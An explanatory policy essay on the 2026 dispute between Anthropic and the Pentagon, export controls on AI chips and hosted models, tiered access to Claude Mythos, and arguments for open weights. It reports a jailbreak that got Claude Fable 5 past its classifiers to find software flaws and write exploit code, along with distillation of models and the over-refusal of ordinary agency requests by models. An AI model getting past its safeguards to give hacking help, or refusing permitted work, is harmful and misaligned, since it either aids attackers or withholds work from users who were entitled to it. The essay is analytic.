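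Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and not an open disagreement about contract terms. The department had not given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, and its records contained no discussion of milder measures. Its risk assessment came from Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the negotiations, although the department's rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

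The case about the 2018 act went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

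Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a security risk covered by the act. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas referred to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. At the hearing in May, he had stressed that models are unpredictable, and Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision at the same hearing.

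| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Government actions under review | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | The department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, or at least the department could reasonably think so |
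| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation under section 3252 is unlawful, and agencies may not enforce the wider bans | The designation under section 4713 stands |

Both rulings can be in force at once. The department may bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the government may not enforce the ban across civilian agencies or tell a defence contractor to stop using Claude in unrelated business.

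The difference is partly due to the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires "an adversary", whereas the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company that has shown no hostility. Critics think the majority interpreted even this wording too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

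The courts probably disagreed about retaliation partly because they were reviewing different actions. The wording of the statutes can't explain the disagreement, since the same First Amendment applied in both courts. Lin was judging a package that included two angry posts and a boycott with no legal basis, so a narrow security motive was hard to believe. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks much more like a customer protecting itself. The judges also differed in how far they would trust the department. Lin wanted some concrete reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

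On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

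The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

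Neither court decided whether the two disputed uses are lawful or wise. Lin could rule for Anthropic without agreeing that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the D.C. Circuit could rule for the department without finding that Claude is reliable enough for them or that mass surveillance of Americans would be legal.

### Could a supplier stop an operation?

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If the company could do that, the department would have a strong reason not to use Claude for anything important.

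But Anthropic gave evidence that it could not interfere with a model in live use, and the government offered none to the contrary. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. Anthropic can supply a new version only as a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. By the summer, the government's lawyers had dropped the claim about live interference and were arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

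Katsas's phrase about "overly constrained" models describes a different danger, that a model will refuse requests because of its training. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented those refusals, because they came from the model's safeguards, not from a contract. The agency needed a version suited to its work and a chance to test it before using it.

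A contract can still delay an operation if the people running the operation intend to comply with it. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. In a missile attack, an officer might not have time to call. The department was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to interfere.

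The argument from dependability is sound, but most of it concerns testing and control over new versions, which matter just as much when the supplier has signed the clause. It supports the clause itself only where officers might otherwise stop to ask permission. If a limit were written in advance, with no exceptions granted by telephone, officers would at least know what they were allowed to do.

### What the law allows

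The promise to obey the law restrains the department only where relevant law exists. Rosen finds significant gaps in the law on both disputed uses, and some existing rules are open to conflicting interpretations.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy revised in January 2023. It requires rigorous testing and requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each attack, or define which level of judgement is appropriate. Because it is an internal policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and a lawyer could argue that a use which breaks it is still "lawful" under a contract.

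The law of armed conflict binds American forces, whatever weapon they use. They may not target civilians, or attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules concern the attack and its likely effects, and do not directly settle how much of the decision a machine may make, a question on which governments have discussed a treaty for years. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve is already in use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and Rosen thinks neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm it may do to civilians.

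American surveillance law mostly controls how the government *obtains* information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's past locations from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker, a firm that collects and sells personal information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did buy phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect, but the Senate did not pass it.

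Suppose an agency buys a year of phone locations, shopping records and advertising data covering several million Americans. Until recently, it would have needed a huge number of analysts to learn much about most of them, so the cost of labour protected people where the law did not. A language model could go through the records and profile each person, including where they worship, which doctor they see and whom they meet. If the purchase was legal, the analysis may well be legal too, and the clause would permit it. Anthropic's exception was meant to forbid this kind of analysis.

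The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That may be true, but the next secretary could decide otherwise. "Mass surveillance" also has no settled legal meaning, so an official could sincerely deny planning it while approving the analysis of purchased data.

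Defenders of government discretion can answer that it is up to Congress to close these gaps. They can argue that if Congress considered a ban on buying data and didn't pass one, a company that imposes the ban by contract is overruling Congress. This is a fair reply for data purchases, which Congress has at least debated. It is weaker for AI analysis of the purchased data, which the law doesn't address largely because the statutes are older than the technology. Until Congress acts, the clause leaves each doubtful case to the department's own lawyers.

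### Who is entitled to decide

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had offered several times to help it switch. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. So the department could have rejected Anthropic's terms and bought from another vendor. Rosen lists ending the contract and inviting new bids among its options.

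A supplier's limit binds a government only if the government signs it, and this one signed in July 2025, which weakens the charge that Anthropic was dictating policy. The point about elections gives officials good reason to insist on their own terms when they buy, but it does not obviously entitle them to punish a company for offering different terms.

Defenders of the department have two serious replies. The first is that the department buys much of its software through contractors, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from products that other companies sell to it. That is a legitimate reason to exclude Anthropic in some way. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

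The other reply is that declining a product gets harder once a force depends on it. Rosen cites reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude in the war with Iran while it was cutting ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace the model. A government that signs in peacetime may find during a war that it cannot safely stop using the product, and the supplier's terms then constrain it more than anyone intended. Still, this is mainly a reason for governments to read the terms closely at the start and keep a second supplier ready.

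The threat to use the Defense Production Act went much further than declining to buy. If Hegseth had carried it out, Anthropic would have had to supply Claude for uses it had publicly refused to support. Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But both would have made refusal so damaging that few companies would try it. The government's later conduct doesn't suggest much fear of Anthropic either. In April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

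Anyone who thinks elected governments should decide still has to say which part of the government. The clause gives the choice to the executive, usually in contracts the public cannot read. Rosen similarly criticises OpenAI's negotiated safeguards because the parties agreed them quickly, in private and without oversight from Congress. She objects to usage policies such as Anthropic's on the grounds that a contract cannot replace proper rules for military AI. A statute that defined mass surveillance, or set a minimum of human control over weapons, would have more democratic legitimacy than a company's policy or a secretary's memorandum. It would also bind every supplier equally, so commanders would no longer have to track several companies' rules.

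Which country's government decides also matters. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models through Palantir, an American software company, and Rosen warns that the designation could leave allies unsure whether they may keep using Claude in joint programmes and who would pay to replace it. British voters have no say over the US secretary of defence. Anthropic's surveillance exception would not have protected them, since it applied only to Americans, and according to Rosen, OpenAI's agreement does not prohibit the mass surveillance of foreigners either.

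## The view that capable systems should be kept from untrusted users and states

Contracts and laws restrain only people who accept them or whom a court can reach. Supporters of denying access conclude that the only dependable way to restrain anyone else is not to supply them with the system. Someone who never had a system cannot misuse it, and the supplier does not have to guess what a customer intends.

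Denying access also blocks harmless uses. If a company refuses to sell to a foreign interior ministry because of the ministry's surveillance programme, the clerks who answer letters about passports cannot use the model either. Supporters accept that loss when the possible harm is very large and the customer has no other supplier.

Governments also use denial against foreign developers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, argues for this approach. The US Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams. The model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, nobody can add the missing safeguards to every copy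 later. CNAS therefore wants the United States to "go on offense" against these developers, who it says depend on smuggled American chips, data centres abroad and the outputs of American models.

A supplier or government can withhold several different things, and each leaks in its own way.

| Point of control | Who operates it | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Governments, through licences that makers and dealers must obtain | Smuggling, and resale through third countries |
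| Rented computing power | Cloud companies and data-centre operators, which check their customers | Customers conceal who owns them |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer or another host | False identities and unauthorised resellers |
| The model itself | The developer's security staff | Theft of the weights, or training a new model on the old one's answers |

### Chips and rented computing power

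Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a developer needs thousands of them. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. It has tightened its controls in stages since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

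But a Chinese developer can rent time on chips in another country and use them over the internet. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. His bill to cover remote access passed the House, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

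A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model.

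Data centres that share work over a network count as a single data centre. The rule also applies if an operator takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences because BIS sees a high risk that dealers there will divert them, though most purchases by American companies are exempt. Tang adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese, Russian, Iranian or Cuban companies must identify their end users.

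That last duty matters most, because the rule works only if somebody finds out who is behind each customer. A Chinese developer can still rent smaller amounts of computing power without triggering the rule, and the rule does not cover someone who only queries a hosted American model.

The most prominent smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. The Information reported that those ties enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

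Smuggling and renting are easy to confuse in such cases. Moving a banned chip to Shanghai breaks American law, but renting out the same chip in Malaysia to a Chinese company may have been legal until November. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Counting every American chip that Chinese companies use would therefore overstate the smuggling, though it would fairly measure how much computing power the controls failed to keep from them.

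It is harder to say how much the controls have set China back. They must slow Chinese developers somewhat, since those developers would hardly smuggle chips or rent them abroad if equally good ones were plentiful at home. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years, but nobody can observe how well they would have done with unlimited chips. If Chinese companies also learned from American models' answers, that would have hidden part of the controls' effect.

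### Exclusion by ownership

A supplier that wants to refuse untrusted customers needs a way to recognise them. The US government's traditional tool is the Entity List, a list of organisations that American firms may supply only with a special licence. A listed company can get round it by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this by issuing the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

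BIS soon suspended the rule for one year, starting on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau acted again. A government may have good reasons for such a bargain, but anyone who relies on export controls for safety has to expect negotiators to sometimes trade them for something else.

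Anthropic adopted a similar test in September 2025, the same month as BIS. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese groups could still reach Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule closed its services to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries Anthropic does not serve, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services.

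Ownership is much easier to check than intention, but it is a poor substitute. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that makes accounting software loses access, however harmless its work, while a company with Chinese investors who hold 45 per cent keeps it, even if those investors effectively run the business. The test is probably most useful against large, established companies, which have public owners and would find it awkward to lie about them. A covert buyer can use a company with no visible connection to China.

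### Tiered access to Claude Mythos

Suppliers can also deny access temporarily or partially. Under tiered access, a supplier gives a capability first, or only, to users it has checked. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and it gave only a handful of organisations access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June it extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of the programme's home page.

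A week later Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners for defensive computer security work, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers screen Fable's requests and answers for dangerous hacking tasks. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that Fable also passes some requests about biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to Opus 4.8, an older model.

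Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless. A programmer who asks Fable to look for security holes in her own code may therefore get the older model's answer, while a Glasswing partner who asks Mythos gets the full capability. Classifiers can also fail, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against "jailbreaks", requests phrased to get past the safeguards.

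The restricted tier depends mostly on the choice of partners. These include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so much depends on how these very large companies decide which employees may use the model. Vetting also favours organisations that the developer already knows of. A small hospital has as much to fear from hackers as a cloud company, but it is much less likely to be invited.

The American government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review in which officials examine powerful models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the review was backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

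Anthropic kept its access tiers when it upgraded both models in September. It still limited the new version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The general public had received a model of the same class after less than three months, but only the version with the strictest safeguards. The delay gave the partners some time to find and fix flaws in their own software.

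### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

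Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, eased the order on 26 June by letting a list of "trusted partners", mostly large American firms and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. The partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable remained unavailable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

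On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day, but foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

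Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. It also reports that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from Moonshot.

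*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the best defence of the order. Loveless writes that if officials feared a jailbreak could give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access "first and adjudicate the technical merits later". That is a reasonable way to treat a possible emergency, but it is less convincing as a defence of an 18-day suspension, since running the same request through a few older models takes an afternoon.

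Officials had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify such an order. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A published scale would make shutdowns more predictable, but the developers drafting it lose money in a shutdown, so a government would want to do its own scoring.

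### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law usually concerns things that cross a border, but Fable's weights did not cross one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether letting a foreigner send the model a question and receive an answer counts as an export.

American export rules cover both sending a controlled item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats the second, called a "deemed export", as a shipment to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California may need a licence to show controlled designs to a visiting colleague from Beijing. The June order could therefore apply to foreign users in America only if answering their questions counts as "releasing" the model.

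The essay argues that chatting with Fable probably does not count as a release of its technology under US export rules. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not one either, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights, design or code.

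Commerce could reply that the answers do reveal the model, because a competitor can collect enough of them to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing the model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the original source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release of the model. This is a strong argument about the wording of the rules, but it would be much weaker as a policy argument if distillation were easy.

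Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Just Security similarly observed that leading models can probably generate technical information that export law restricts, regardless of who holds the weights. This theory would apply to an answer that explained how to build a guidance system, but it does not fit the June letter, which named the two models without identifying any controlled item they would help to make.

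The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but it applied equally to a Canadian student and a Russian officer. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the department's position "novel". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

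The Trump administration's November rule on chips did not settle the question, and it deleted the only category written for models. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put the weights of the largest closed models under export control, but not those of open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule. The United States now has a detailed rule about renting chips but none about model weights. The only precedent on access to hosted models is a withdrawn letter.

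### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the whole model without the provider's filters. Distillation copies the model less completely but needs no break-in, only answers to a huge number of questions. The provider can try to detect and close accounts that collect answers this way, but each question may look like ordinary use.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve its new open-weight model, Kimi K3, and alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. Axios had reported on 20 July that the administration was considering restrictions, possibly including the Entity List. Four days later, according to Notebookcheck, Kratsios defended open models and called legitimate distillation a vital part of open development. He now objected only to covert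 distillation. The Trivium China Podcast noted that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions.

The timing leaves some doubt. Fable had been on public sale for only about three weeks in total when the dispute began, enough time for a late round of fine-tuning but not for building a large model from scratch. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, but that is a different accusation.

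Tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute provide some indirect evidence. The two bodies gave models 41 real flaws in Chrome and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and gained full control in 20 cases. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and never gained full control, although it does well on general tests.

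A possible explanation from The Decoder is that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have collected plenty of programming and general knowledge but very few attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured abilities that the public cannot use. If this explanation is right, tiered access has a benefit that its designers seldom mention, because a developer that copies the public version does not get the abilities reserved for the restricted one. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking ability or lacked the computing power, and the results would look much the same.

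OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people often post such answers online, and it means that a resemblance between two models cannot prove covert distillation. A provider's records of who sent which queries would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

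### What remains after the weights are public

None of these measures can recall a published model. A Tech Policy Press article quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who points out that an American ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies and researchers. The article still argues that safety reviews will have no force unless governments find a way to restrict open models that fail them.

Khawam (2026) takes a position between these two in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints". The controls would apply to something else the model's users need instead of the model file.

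Computing power is an obvious thing to restrict. One person can run a small model on a laptop, but a ministry that wants to analyse millions of intercepted calls with a large one needs many chips, whether it buys or rents them. Chip controls and checks on cloud customers can therefore limit the scale of a harmful use even when the model is freely available. They also make it more expensive to train the next model. They do very little to prevent harms that need little computing power, such as the fake nudes in the Sol Ecom case.

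The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that the debate overstates the long-term importance of computing power and neglects the places where people use AI, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. Most businesses use models through cloud services, so a host that checks its customers can turn away many casual wrongdoers. The argument is weaker for a state that owns its data centres, because the state is then its own host, and limiting its supply of chips is one of the few measures left.

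### Help for rivals and harm to allies

Critics of denying access say it helps the suppliers it is meant to hold back. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in Lawfare that the day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the market's response.

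Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before the shutdown, which can have changed only the release date or the advertising. The effect on buyers is more serious. *Model Panic*, from R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that the shutdown revealed a "kill switch" in American AI. A hospital in Brazil that had built its records system on Fable would have lost it on a Friday night because of a dispute it had no part in. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would have kept running.

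*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes from the reversal that such a restriction is difficult to sustain while others offer comparable capabilities. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further, arguing that governments should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs. It says the firms that provide access to models are often better placed to act. Those firms can at least close individual accounts, as Anthropic could have done in June if it had found a customer using Amazon's technique for an attack.

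These objections are much stronger against the June order than against chip controls. The order stopped hundreds of millions of potential users from reaching a model whose disputed ability was available elsewhere. The chip rules name particular countries, leave nearly everyone else free to buy, and concern a product that China cannot yet easily replace. They still cause some trouble for allies and neutral countries. A Thai university that wants advanced chips must now wait for a licence from Washington because dealers in Thailand or neighbouring countries may be diverting them.

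Glasswing partners, many of them outside the United States, used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. After they lost access in June, it returned first to a list of American organisations. A foreign bank or power company in the programme was left without its best defensive tool, while attackers could still use any other model. A government that wants allies to rely on its companies' AI for their defence would need to tell them in advance what could cause it to cut off their access, and have some way to preserve that access when the suspected danger lies elsewhere.

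## The view that open release and stronger defences work better than restriction

Some researchers think developers and governments worry too much about who can get a model and too little about what happens when someone misuses it. They would let developers release the weights of most models and would strengthen defences where the harm occurs, such as at mail servers, banks and laboratories. After the shutdown of June 2026, governments that did not want a foreign supplier to be able to switch off their AI had their own reason to support open weights.

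The view rests on three arguments: models often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, restrictions mainly burden honest users, and dependence on a few suppliers is itself a danger. A reader can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others.

### What the model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a model's output is harmful depends on context. For example, someone might ask a model for a short message telling a colleague that a deadline is urgent and that she must open the attached file. Either a manager or a thief could send that message. In the thief's case, the malicious part is the file, which the model never receives. A model that refused every such request would be useless for ordinary email.

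Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can misuse AI through requests that look harmless. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask about is general biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse bioengineers too. They also cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could get accurate news summaries from a model that never outputs falsehoods, then add the misleading part himself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work on messages people write without AI.

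They accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also listed fake nudes of real people, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nudes, because honest users lose much less from that than from blocking all email. This is a substantial concession, since it makes refusal by the model a reasonable defence wherever honest users would lose little if a whole category were blocked. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it.

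The argument from context was also stronger in 2024, when people mostly asked models for single pieces of text. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has information about nearly the whole crime. A careful criminal can still divide the work so that no one model has much of that information, but this takes more effort and skill.

The argument also does not favour open weights in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to spot afterwards, from the hundreds of requests an account has made, than by judging a single request as it arrives, and only a host can review an account's requests in this way. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on refusals, but anyone who wants to release the weights needs further reasons.

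### The cost to honest users

One argument for open release is that honest users vastly outnumber criminals, so even an accurate filter mostly stops honest ones. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests for persuasive emails come from fraudsters. A filter catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 9,999 honest requests, about 111 for every fraudulent one it catches. The fraudsters also have more reason than the honest users to look for another tool.

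Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, extends this to whole countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that large models need. By another estimate, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. A country without such machines cannot train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language. If open weights were no longer available, it would have to send its citizens' data to a foreign provider or do without the model.

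Gomes also argues that restriction without an approved alternative pushes people towards tools that nobody oversees. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans when the tool is useful and easy to reach. But employees using public services that their employers have forbidden are in a very different position from a state that loses access to a model's weights. The survey also cannot show whether the bans reduced total use.

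Defences outside the model burden even people who may never use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Because anyone can now fake a photograph, for example, everyone has to check photographs more carefully. Developers keep the profits from useful applications while banks, schools and mail providers pay for the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to pay part of that cost, but say there is no legal way to make them do so.

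### AI that no foreign supplier can switch off

In a longer essay from 2025, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. Technology companies made a similar point in an open letter of 24 July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia also published, says that open weights let customers control their data and avoid dependence on one provider. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks". Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it can sell chips to everyone who runs a model at home.

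Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the minority of models that might have such capabilities, and about who should decide which ones do.

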